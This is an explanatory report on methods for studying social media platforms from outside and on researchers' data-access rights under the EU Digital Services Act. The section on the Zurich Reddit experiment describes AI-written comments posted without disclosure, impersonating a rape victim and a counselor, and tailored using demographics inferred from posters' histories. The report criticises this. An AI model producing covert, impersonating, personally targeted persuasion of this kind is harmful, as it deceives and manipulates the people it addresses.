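Meta could make reproduction possible without letting any posts leave the clean room. It would have to keep the data behind each published study there, along with a working version of the software, and give reviewers temporary access. But that would mean keeping posts that users have since deleted, so it would need privacy safeguards like those of any other controlled archive.

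## What can researchers learn without the platform's permission?

Researchers who can't get or don't trust a company's tools can study its platform from the user's side. They can copy public pages, ask people for their own records, change what volunteers see in their browsers, or create accounts that behave like users. None of this needs the company's approval, though the company can make it difficult.

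### Copying public posts

Scrapers open web pages as a browser would and copy chosen details, such as a post's text, date and number of likes. They miss private and deleted posts, and their results can depend on when and where they run. They are most useful for checking official data, as when Entrena-Serrano and colleagues found public videos missing from TikTok's Research API.

A second team can rerun a scraper only until the site changes. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues, 2025) found that TikTok changed the structure of its pages a few times during the study, and that the structure differed between countries. Terms of service usually forbid scraping, but that alone doesn't make it illegal.

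Community archives, such as Pushshift for Reddit and the Community Archive for X, are more stable because other teams can use the same saved copy. Their bias depends on how the posts were collected. A program may miss posts on busy days, and people who volunteer their posts are not typical users.

Researchers need no workaround to study open networks. Bluesky publishes a live stream of public posts, likes and follows that anyone can read for free, so two teams can record the same events and compare their copies. It also lets outsiders write their own feeds, so a researcher can test a ranking algorithm directly on volunteers. Mastodon consists of thousands of independent servers that exchange posts but set their own rules, so someone who collects only from the largest will miss smaller communities. The bigger problem is that findings about people on these networks may not hold for X, let alone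 TikTok, since many of them joined because they disliked what had happened to Twitter.

### Who donates their data?

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. In data donation, a participant requests this copy, waits for the platform to prepare it, and opens it in a tool that the researchers supply. The tool extracts the relevant parts, such as a list of watched videos. The participant can delete anything too private before sending the rest to the researchers.

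Donated records show what individuals saw, which a list of public posts can't. NORC's *Data Donation* describes an analysis of records from TikTok, Facebook and Instagram in which 10 percent of users saw about half of the gambling content.

But few people donate their data. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* surveyed 2,318 users of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube or TikTok in Germany in 2024. Only 297 of them (12.8 percent) donated data from any platform, although the researchers paid €5 for the first donation. Among TikTok users, the rate was 5.8 percent. Six months later, 68 percent of the original donors did not donate again.

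Many people who agree to donate their data never complete the donation. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a study in which about 80 percent of people were willing to donate but only a third of those succeeded. *How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) found that more people drop out when researchers request data covering a longer period, largely because the platform takes longer to deliver the files.

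A low donation rate does no harm if donors resemble everyone else. But suppose researchers want to know how many political videos the average TikTok user sees in a week, and people interested in politics are three times as likely to donate. The donors will then be more interested in politics than the average user.

| | Interested in politics | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users invited | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
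| Political videos each sees per week | 50 | 10 | 22 on average |
| Share who donate | 12% | 4% | 6.4% |
| Donors | 36 | 28 | 64 |

The 64 donors see an average of 32.5 political videos, since (36 × 50 + 28 × 10) / 64 = 32.5. The researchers would overestimate the true figure of 22 by nearly half. Inviting ten times as many people would produce the same overestimate, but it would look more precise.

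As with missing posts, the researchers can correct this by weighting the two groups, but only if they know what share of users are interested in politics. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), which collected chatbot logs, found that people with higher well-being were less likely to donate them. A researcher who hadn't asked about well-being couldn't have corrected for that.

A second team can reproduce the analysis if donors let the researchers share the donated files. Replication is harder because platforms decide what the copy contains. During the German study, TikTok typically supplied three months of viewing history and Instagram only seven days. Facebook changed the format of its files during the second round, and the researchers' software failed to read an unknown number of donations.

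### Reordering people's feeds on X

Donated records can show that people who see hostile posts are more hostile, but not whether the posts caused the hostility. To test that, researchers have to change what people see.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran an experiment on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign without the company's help. They published it in *Science* in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Participants installed a browser extension, which can change a web page before the user sees it, as an ad blocker does.

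Whenever a participant opened X's "For You" feed, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of partisan or antidemocratic hostility, including support for political violence, and flagged posts that showed at least four. The server then returned the feed in a new order. The whole process added about three seconds the first time the feed loaded.

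The 1,256 people who completed the study used X for ten days, and the extension did not change their feeds for the first three. After that, one experiment moved flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 percent. A parallel experiment added flagged posts, which raised exposure by 23 percent. Each experiment had a randomly assigned control group with an unchanged feed.

The 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* reports how warmly participants felt toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.5 points colder. The team equates each shift with at least three years of change in American partisan feeling. The 95 percent confidence intervals ran from 0.2 to 4.1 points and from 0.2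 to 4.8 points, respectively, so the true effects could be tiny. The final survey took place only a day after the experiment, too soon to show whether the effects last.

The participants were a narrow group. Of the 5,626 people who began the screening, 22 percent finished the study. The extension worked only in Chrome and Edge on desktop computers, which excluded anyone who used X only on a phone. The team also required participants' feeds to be at least 5 percent political.

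Anyone can download the data and code and rerun the statistics. Three of the scripts give slightly different results because the team had to withhold participants' ages under the data archive's privacy rules, but the conclusions stay the same. The public files contain survey answers and exposure figures but no posts, so a second team can't use them to check the language model's labels. To replicate the experiment, that team would have to recruit new volunteers and adapt the extension to X's current website. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, warn that a platform's later changes may invalidate findings from experiments run with its help, and later changes to X may also invalidate the findings of this experiment.

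The experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) needed even less software, because in 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The team randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became somewhat more conservative. For example, 25 percent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who didn't switch. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people keep following the accounts the algorithm led them to.

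In Meta's 2020 election study, turning off the algorithm didn't measurably affect political attitudes, but Facebook's algorithm might already have had a lasting effect before the experiment began. X and Facebook differ, so the new result doesn't show that this happened, but it does mean the Meta study is no longer good evidence that feed algorithms have no political influence.

Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on hostility toward the other party, whereas Piccardi and colleagues did. The two results are compatible because Gauthier's team switched the whole feed, which changed many things at once, while Piccardi's team targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility.

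### Accounts that imitate users

Researchers can't see the years of clicks behind a real person's feed. To learn how a recommender responds to a particular history, they can create sock puppets, which are accounts that software operates to imitate users.

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether TikTok treated the two parties' supporters alike. Every week for 27 weeks, the researchers set up 21 new accounts on phones with faked locations in New York, Texas and Georgia. Eighteen of the accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, and the other three had no such training. All 21 then watched whatever TikTok recommended for six days, pausing for an hour after every ten videos to avoid bot detection. Three language models classified the videos from their transcripts.

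Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5 percent more content that matched their politics than Democratic-trained accounts did. Democratic-trained accounts saw about 7.5 percent more content from the opposing side, mostly attacks on Democrats. Differences in likes, views and other engagement didn't explain the gap.

The training may explain some of the skew. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* acknowledges that its Republican channels belonged more often to independent creators and its Democratic ones to officeholders, so TikTok may have responded to the style of video as well as the party. The team also had to discard 244 of its 567 runs because of bans, lost connections and other problems. The 2025 preprint *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* reports that transcripts existed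 for only 23 percent of the different videos recommended, although a check of videos without transcripts found a similar partisan mix.

Nobody can repeat that audit exactly, because the election is over and TikTok strengthened its bot detection soon afterwards. In *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 sock puppets during the same election. But they studied how much news and politics reached accounts with different interests, so their work isn't a direct replication.

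Mosnar and colleagues found it hard to replicate two older TikTok audits. The attempt took about nine person-months. One team's published code lacked essential parts, and the other's was no longer online. The original bots had looked for videos about a sports event that was long over. TikTok banned five of the new bots near the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned them so quickly that the team gave up there.

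The older audits had found that following a creator influenced recommendations most. In early 2025, Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video longer had the strongest effect. They then used the GDPR to request the records TikTok held on their bots. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing, apparently because TikTok's website didn't register them. Follows may therefore have had less effect because the recommender never received them, not because the algorithm had changed.

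The results also depended on how the team measured similarity. When the team compared feeds by the share of hashtags they had in common, accounts in different countries seemed to see almost unrelated videos. When it counted two videos as similar if they shared at least one hashtag, the foreign feeds were about 65 percent similar to the American ones, while the American feeds were 80 to 90 percent similar to each other.

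Later audits include useful safeguards. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), passively watching partisan videos wasn't enough to make an account's recommendations clearly partisan. The researchers therefore used a different method to train 25 accounts, and checked their recommendations before relying on them. Without such a check, an audit might find no bias only because its bots were badly trained. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube, ran its accounts on computers in Kyrgyzstan instead of faking the location, and used each account only once so that earlier viewing couldn't affect the next test.

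### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Unlike the participants in both X experiments, the people in a University of Zurich experiment had not agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers secretly posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people invite others to argue against their views and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds.

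The team's unpublished summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains the method. Language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, another model chose the best, and a researcher checked it for harmful content before an account posted it. For some posts, a model also used the poster's last 100 posts and comments to infer their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics so that the reply could target them.

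The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and analyzed 478, leaving out those whose authors later deleted them. Targeted replies won a delta 18 percent of the time and untargeted ones 17 percent, compared with 3 percent for human comments.

The moderators told the community about the experiment in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they objected that nobody had asked them or the users, and that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They also accused the team of adding the personal targeting without a new ethics review, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical".

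The researchers apologized for breaking the community's rule against AI comments but argued that the question was important enough to justify it. They said that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible, and people who know they are arguing with a machine may indeed react differently. Still, the researchers could have recruited volunteers who agreed in advance that some replies might come from AI. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum. That method deceives nobody, but it can't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind.

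The university warned the lead researcher but at first refused to block publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. It later told 404 Media that the results would not be published. Other researchers therefore have only a short summary of a much-discussed finding, and they cannot ethically repeat the experiment as it was run.

The summary is also weak evidence that AI argues six times better than people. The researchers dropped more than half of the posts and didn't include the human comments in the random assignment, and some AI comments relied on invented life stories. Targeting, the most intrusive part, made no clear difference.

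A moderator told Retraction Watch that the community is happy to help researchers who ask first, but that manipulating members is unacceptable. That distinction is reasonable, but observation without permission also raises problems. Scrapers copy posts from people who never agreed to be studied, and sock puppets break platform rules partly meant to stop propaganda networks. Mosnar and colleagues accept that platforms need to ban bots, but want an exception for legitimate research.

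### What outsiders can't see

None of these methods shows which posts an algorithm considered and rejected. Piccardi and colleagues could only reorder what X had already selected, and they had to take any hostile posts they added from other participants' feeds. Ibrahim and colleagues can't say whether TikTok's partisan gap came from deliberate design or from the way its system responded to the available videos. No experiment on a few thousand volunteers can show how politicians and influencers would change their posts if a platform reordered everyone's feed.

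Companies' own A/B tests are even harder for outside researchers to study. If TikTok tried a new ranking on a random 1 percent of accounts, a team with 21 sock puppets would have only a 19 percent chance (1 − 0.99²¹) of having at least one in the test group. The team wouldn't know which account it was and would struggle to detect the effect of the new ranking, because recommendations vary so much anyway. When Mosnar and colleagues ran two accounts that behaved identically, the hashtags in their feeds were only about 10 percent similar. If TikTok then abandoned the new ranking, only the company would have a record of its effect on users.

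## What data does the EU Digital Services Act entitle researchers to?

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers the right to apply for some of the records that sock puppets and data donations can't reveal, including the results of a company's A/B tests. Ohme and Seiling (2026), in *Finally, Access*, describe this as the first legal right of independent researchers to platform data in the public interest. The right covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT has been one of them since August 2026.

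The research must concern systemic risks to society. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list the main categories as illegal content, gender-based violence, and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public security, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

### Two routes to the data

Under Article 40(12), researchers can request data from the company if it is publicly accessible on the service's website or app, such as public posts and their like counts. Article 40(4) covers data in general, including records that only the company can see. Researchers apply for this data to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. If the regulator approves the application, the researcher becomes a "vetted researcher" for that request only.

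Both routes require researchers to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and show that they need the data they request, but the other rules differ between the two.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Researchers in general, including those at nonprofits | Only researchers affiliated with a research organization |
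| Purpose | To detect, identify and understand systemic risks in the EU | The same, and to assess what companies do to reduce those risks |
| Data | What the service displays publicly, in real time where technically possible | Any data the research needs |
| Who decides | The company | The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base |
| Cost to researchers | No rule | No rule |
| Timetable | "Without undue delay" | A decision within 80 working days, then time for the company to object |
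| Duty to publish | None | Results must be free to read |

The term "research organization" comes from EU copyright law and covers more than universities. It may include civil society groups that do scientific research to support a public-interest mission, according to *Article 40 DSA*, a set of answers from Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán. A freelancer without any such affiliation can use only the public-data route. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) points out that neither route depends on where the researcher lives. So a team in Brazil could apply, as long as it studied a risk in the EU.

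The public-data route is simpler, but the company decides who may study it. Researchers it turns down can complain to a coordinator or to the Commission. However, the Commission acts only if it suspects a systematic violation, and doesn't rule on individual refusals.

Article 40(12) doesn't mention scraping. Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025) reads it as allowing researchers to scrape what a service displays. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the Commission likewise found, in a decision against X, that companies can't ban such scraping by contract or set prices that restrict research.

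### What vetted researchers can ask for

The detailed rules for non-public data are in a delegated act, a regulation in which the Commission fills in parts of a law. The Commission adopted it in July 2025, and it has applied since October 29 of that year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives these examples of data that researchers can request:

- the content that individual users saw, how they responded to it, and the data that the service used to personalize their recommendations
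- users' profiles and their networks of contacts
- ad targeting and ad prices
- tests of new features before launch, including A/B test results
- records of how moderation systems work and have changed, and archives of moderated posts and accounts
- prices, quantities and characteristics of goods sold through the service

Several of these would fill gaps that other methods leave. Viewing histories from TikTok's servers wouldn't be limited to users who volunteer to donate them. An archive of moderated videos could include those that TikTok removes before they reach its Research API.

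Applicants have to describe the data they want, including its format and scope, and justify each request, but only the company knows exactly what it records and how long it keeps it. Seiling and colleagues cite an earlier paper that calls this a standoff, because researchers can't know what to ask for and companies demand precise requests. Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) makes the same criticism. Coordinators could ease the problem by interpreting the law generously, as Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026) urge in *Seeing in the dark*.

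The delegated act requires each company to publish a data catalogue that describes the data it holds and how they are structured, and suggests ways for researchers to access them. The catalogue should cover the risks that the company has identified in its annual risk assessments. It doesn't have to be complete, and companies can reuse documentation they wrote for advertisers or app developers. Researchers may request data that the catalogue leaves out, but they have to guess that the data exist.

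*Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) compared the catalogues that companies began publishing in November 2025. Meta and Google linked to existing datasets and APIs. TikTok, Amazon and Temu provided tables of mainly numerical measures. The online fashion retailer Zalando offered the widest range, including A/B tests and documents about moderation. These differences more likely reflect what each company chose to list than how much data it records.

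Seiling and colleagues suggest that applicants look for clues about what data a company holds by comparing its catalogue with its other documentation and with presentations by its employees. Coordinators must also publish an overview of each request they send to a company, which lets later applicants see what earlier ones obtained. The portal doesn't show rejected applications, so applicants can't learn from other teams' wrong guesses.

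### One request, step by step

Suppose three researchers at a university in Vienna want to know whether TikTok's recommender steers teenagers toward videos about extreme dieting. The systemic risk they are studying is harm to minors. They want the recommendation histories, without names, of 50,000 EU users under 18 for the first half of 2026, and the results of any A/B tests of the recommender during those months.

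The team applies through the Commission's online portal. Each member proves that they are affiliated with the university, declares that they are independent of commercial interests and commits to publishing the results free of charge. The application also covers the funding, the data, the planned research, the risks to users' privacy and the team's security measures. Viewing histories could reveal that a teenager has an eating disorder, so the team would almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment, a formal analysis of how the research could harm the people in the data. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells applicants to check first whether public data would be enough.

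The application includes a short summary of the topic, the company and the requested data, and TikTok will receive that summary. An earlier draft of the delegated act required an abstract of the whole project, and Seiling and colleagues were among those who worried that companies could use the abstract to tamper with the data. The shorter summary reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because TikTok would still learn that someone was studying dieting videos.

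The Vienna team can submit the application to Austria's coordinator, which checks that it is complete and writes an initial assessment. Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the decision because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland. In autumn 2025, Coimisiún na Meán was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next*. The team could also apply to Coimisiún na Meán directly, but it encourages EU researchers to start with their own coordinator because it expects many applications. It assesses only documents in English or Irish, whichever route the team takes.

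Within 80 working days, Coimisiún na Meán must either explain why it is rejecting the application or send TikTok a reasoned request. The request sets the dates on which access begins and ends, and specifies how TikTok must provide the data. Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009*, as amended in 2024, requires TikTok to comply with the request and the regulator to give the researchers a copy of it.

TikTok then has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds. The first is that it doesn't have the data, for example because it never recorded them or because encryption prevents access. The second is that providing them would create significant weaknesses in its security or in its protection of trade secrets and other confidential information. It must also propose an alternative. TikTok might offer histories from July onward if it had deleted the older ones, or ask the team to view the A/B test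 results only on its own servers. Commercial interests alone don't justify an automatic refusal, though they can justify stricter conditions.

Coimisiún na Meán has 15 days to decide on the changes. If TikTok disagrees with the decision, it has five working days to request mediation, which the regulator may decline. If the regulator accepts, mediation must start within 20 working days of the request and end within another 40, and TikTok pays for it. If the two sides can't agree, the regulator's decision stands.

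These deadlines add up to about eight months, or 175 working days by Seiling and colleagues' count. They treat this total as an upper limit, but the process could take longer. The regulator can extend its first deadline if it gives reasons and a new date. TikTok could also go to court. The law firm Matheson advises in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that a company may need to use Irish appeal routes if it believes the researchers aren't entitled to any data.

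For data this sensitive, the regulator would probably require a secure processing environment, a closed system like Meta's clean room. TikTok or an outside organization could run it. The operator would have to log everyone's access and provide enough computing power for the research. TikTok would also have to supply documentation, such as changelogs and codebooks that explain each variable.

Unless the reasoned request mentioned such restrictions, TikTok couldn't add its own rules on deleting or refreshing the data, or limit the use of standard software, if doing so might hinder the research. This improves on the 30-day refresh rule of its Research API.

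After finishing the research, the team must publish its results free of charge and without violating users' privacy. It must do so "within a reasonable period", which Article 40 doesn't define. The regulator can end access early if the researchers stop meeting the conditions, for example by taking money from one of TikTok's competitors, but it must let them respond first.

### What critics object to

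Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell studied ten responses to the Commission's consultation and found that companies favored narrow meanings. The responses covered 15 of the 25 designated services. Booking.com and Amazon wanted the term to cover only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to sharing raw data. Meta argued that companies shouldn't have to create new data for researchers. Annabell warns that such readings could become the default and push aside qualitative research, such as a study of the internal documents in which a company decided how to moderate hate speech.

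The lack of a definition can also help researchers. Coimisiún na Meán accepts requests for any type of data that meets the conditions, and a definition the companies had helped negotiate might well have been narrower. Meta's argument is harder to answer, because the delegated act acknowledges that a company can't provide data that don't exist. Researchers probably can't use Article 40 to make TikTok record which videos its recommender considered and rejected if it doesn't already do so.

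Another objection is that research must concern systemic risk in the EU. *Part II Access to Data for Research*, a report on EU digital law, notes that even Article 40 doesn't give a general right to data for research. A sociologist studying how friendships form online or a team studying only a US election would have trouble qualifying. Seiling and colleagues add that the concept of systemic risk is vague and that companies have a large role in interpreting it.

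The vagueness can also help researchers, because the DSA's list of risks is a minimum and coordinators help decide what belongs on it. The list already covers much of the research that platforms have disrupted, including work on hate speech and election campaigns. The limit to EU risks has the reasonable purpose of avoiding a worldwide right of access under EU law. These restrictions hurt basic research the most.

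The security requirements are a more practical barrier. Goanta and Iamnitchi's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes their team's application for TikTok data, submitted through the Dutch coordinator on the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected it in February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions, including data security. The team also failed to prove that its members worked at universities, because the documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. One day after the team received its rejection, MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the regulator's guidance for applicants.

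Goanta and Iamnitchi advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Universities that collaborate may also need contracts that settle who is liable for a data breach. Seiling and colleagues warn that only the best-resourced institutions may be able to do all this. Pierri and colleagues describe a related problem for early-career researchers, who need data access to win grants but need funding to pursue access.

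Strict security is justified for teenagers' viewing histories, and Goanta and Iamnitchi themselves say that, as citizens, they would be disappointed without it. The delegated act requires coordinators to match the conditions to the sensitivity of the data, so a request for aggregate test results should need less protection. But much of the burden, such as translating employment records, does not protect users' privacy. Universities could share secure systems and standard contracts, which would reduce the burden without weakening the protection.

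Researchers who want to compare platforms have to apply separately for each one. If the Vienna team also wanted data from Instagram and YouTube, it would have to meet every condition three times. It might get access on different dates or in separate secure environments, which could make it impossible to combine the data. Each application has to describe the data separately because each company keeps different records, but there is less reason to check the same researchers' affiliations and independence three times.

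### Can a second team get the same data?

Article 40 doesn't mention reproduction, and the current guidance makes it difficult. The Vienna team couldn't give its data to another team that wanted to rerun the analysis. Coimisiún na Meán says that vetted researchers may not share data with anyone outside the approved application, including peer reviewers, or reuse it for another project without applying again. This guidance isn't binding, but it fits Article 40, which ties access to the research described in the application.

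A second team could submit its own application, and the published overview of the first request would help it ask for the same data. It would have to convince the regulator that checking an earlier finding contributes to the understanding of systemic risks, which Article 40 doesn't settle. The case for accepting such a request is strong, though, because the Commission expects researchers' findings to help it enforce the DSA, and checking those findings would make it less likely to act on a mistaken one.

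The data may no longer exist, which is the harder problem. Neither Article 40 nor the delegated act requires a company to preserve a dataset after researchers have used it. If the second team applied in 2028, TikTok might reply that it had deleted the histories from early 2026, which would be a valid reason to change the request. TikTok would have to propose an alternative, such as newer histories. The second team could use those to attempt a replication, but not a reproduction.

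If the first research team used the data in a secure environment, the data stay with the company or the outside operator, and the team can't take a copy. If the company sent files, the team stores them under the conditions in the reasoned request. Neither Coimisiún na Meán nor the Commission holds a copy for the researchers.

The rules set no minimum or maximum storage period. The coordinator chooses the date when access ends, after considering how long the team plans to store the data and how it will destroy them. The rules include no explicit procedure for extending access. If a journal asked the Vienna team for another analysis after access ended, the team would have to apply again and could wait another 80 working days or more. The rules also don't specify whether the operator of a secure environment should keep or delete the data once access ends.

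The delegated act doesn't cover access to public data under Article 40(12), as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes, so the act's limits on companies' deletion and refresh rules don't apply there. Companies set their own terms instead, such as X's ban on sharing data outside the approved team. Vetted researchers who hold private data, such as teenagers' viewing histories, may therefore have more protection from a company's deletion rules than researchers who hold public posts.

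A team can prepare for reproduction in its first application. An application can include any number of researchers, so the Vienna team could add a group from another university to rerun the analysis independently. Every member of that group would have to meet the conditions, and anyone joining later would need a new application. The team could also ask the regulator to make TikTok keep a fixed copy of the data in the secure environment. The regulator has broad power to set the conditions of access, but it is unclear whether it could order a company to keep data for researchers who haven't applied yet.

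Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that highly sensitive research may need new forms of peer review, such as letting reviewers briefly inspect the data inside the secure environment. Under the current guidance, however, reviewers would have to apply separately and be approved as vetted researchers, and journals usually choose reviewers only after the research is finished and keep their names secret.

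## Has the Digital Services Act improved access in practice?

Researchers have been able to apply for public data under Article 40 since August 2023 and for non-public data since October 2025. Some have obtained public data, but in one case they had to go to court first. By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have obtained non-public data.

### Why the Commission fined X

On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) lists three violations: a paid "verified" badge that misled users, an inadequate public archive of ads, and obstruction of researchers' access to public data. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that obstructing researchers' access accounted for €40 million of the fine.

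The Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives posted a partly redacted copy of the Commission's reasoning on January 28, 2026, before the Commission had published it. The committee said it had obtained the document under subpoena.

Article 40 began to apply to X on August 28, 2023. For the next ten weeks, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), researchers could pay for X's ordinary API or write to a general email address. X had never told them the address was for data requests, and none of the researchers the Commission interviewed knew about it. X opened an application form on November 9, four weeks after the Commission first asked about researchers' access. It received 151 applications in two months but approved none before January 26, 2024.

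By May 8, 2024, X had given access to 12 researchers, whereas Twitter's old academic program had served thousands. Marsh and Seiling found one unredacted acceptance rate, 4.7 percent in May 2024. If those 12 researchers made up the 4.7 percent, X had received about 255 applications. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) quotes 4.7 percent as X's general rate, but it is an early figure, and X was still reviewing some applications at the time.

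X had three employees reviewing applications, all part-time. They questioned one applicant for four months, then rejected the application because the applicant was outside the EU, which X had known from the start. Another researcher wrote a proposal about misinformation during elections that was meant to be "impossible for X to reject". X approved it, but first asked three times for confirmation that the project wouldn't cover misinformation more broadly.

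The form also asked about board members, shareholders and "indirect" funding. Two researchers told the Commission they feared X was using the form to find out who paid for research in their field. The fear was understandable, since X had already sued some of its critics, but it isn't evidence of what X did with the answers.

Most of these details come from the Commission's preliminary findings of July 2024. The final decision upheld all the main complaints about access except the one about how long access lasted. X gave successful applicants about six months, even when they had asked for more. One researcher whose project ran until September 2026 got access until June 2024. X said it would grant extensions to researchers who still qualified. Short access periods also hinder reproduction, because X's ordinary API terms require users to delete their data soon after access ends.

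The Commission rejected X's reading of Article 40 on five points that affect researchers at other platforms too.

| Issue | What X did | The Commission's position |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Sent researchers to its paid API | Fees unlawfully restrict research, particularly if there is no free alternative |
| Affiliation | Told staff to reject applicants without a suitable affiliation | Researchers don't need an affiliation to get public data |
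| Location | Rejected researchers based outside the EU | The research must help explain risks in the EU, but researchers can live anywhere |
| Topic | Wanted research to be "directly and exclusively" about EU risks | Researchers can study other places too if this helps explain risks in the EU |
| Scraping | Banned it in its terms of service | A company can't use a contract to ban eligible researchers from scraping public data |

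The position on topics could help many researchers. For example, a researcher comparing influence campaigns in US, Brazilian and German elections could qualify if the comparison helped explain the risk in Germany. Marsh and Seiling note that it is still unclear whether everything the researcher publishes from the data must also concern EU risks.

X challenged the fine in February 2026, and the case was still pending in July, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). The EU courts could still overturn the Commission's interpretation. Until they rule, other companies have reason to follow it, because the Commission can fine them too.

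### What X has promised

X had 90 working days, until about mid-April 2026, to propose a fix for researchers' access. The European Commission accepted the plan in mid-July. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will screen applications faster, provide data free of charge and stop banning eligible researchers from scraping public data. It has six months to make these changes, until about mid-January 2027, and must then submit an outside audit.

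The European Board for Digital Services, the joint body of the national regulators, concluded in June that the audit measures in X's plan were insufficient, and that the whole plan was therefore insufficient too. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

The Board was right to focus on the audit. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, note that X promises "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them. An auditor could confirm that X has a form, charges nothing and answers quickly, even if its API leaves out half of what users see. Bekavac and Palmieri want the auditor to compare the API's results with posts that users saw, as they did in their audit of Meta and TikTok. In that audit, TikTok's API supplied only 32 of the 186 data fields that TikTok sent to a user's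 browser.

Bekavac and Palmieri also point out that X replaced its auditor after receiving the only critical report in the first round of the DSA's yearly audits. This is a good reason for the Commission to check the new auditor's method as well as its conclusion, although it doesn't prove that the new auditor is lenient.

X's promise on scraping is also limited. X has agreed that its contract won't forbid eligible researchers from scraping, but it could still block their programs with technical measures. Marsh and Seiling read the decision as letting eligible researchers scrape without asking first, because waiting for permission could cause an illegal delay. If X blocked them, they would then have to show that they qualified. Cautious researchers may still prefer to ask first, since a block during an election could leave a permanent gap in their data.

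X's terms still banned scraping without written permission in May 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026). X revised them again on October 9, and its *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) announced that disputes with users outside the EU, the UK and a few other European countries would go to Texas courts. It is unclear whether the revision also included the promised exception for researchers. If X adds the exception, the Commission's reading would entitle a Brazilian researcher studying an EU risk to scrape, but the researcher might have to defend that right in a Texas court.

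### Meta, TikTok and AliExpress

In October 2025, the Commission also reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. Preliminary findings are formal accusations that a company can answer before the Commission decides. In X's case, the decision came 17 months after the preliminary findings.

In the same findings, the Commission accused Meta of making it hard for users to report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. Meta settled that part on November 30, 2026, when the Commission made Meta's commitments legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will be able to reach the reporting tool in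 two clicks instead of 11 to 20. The commitments don't change the Meta Content Library, and the accusations about researchers' access appear to be unresolved for both companies.

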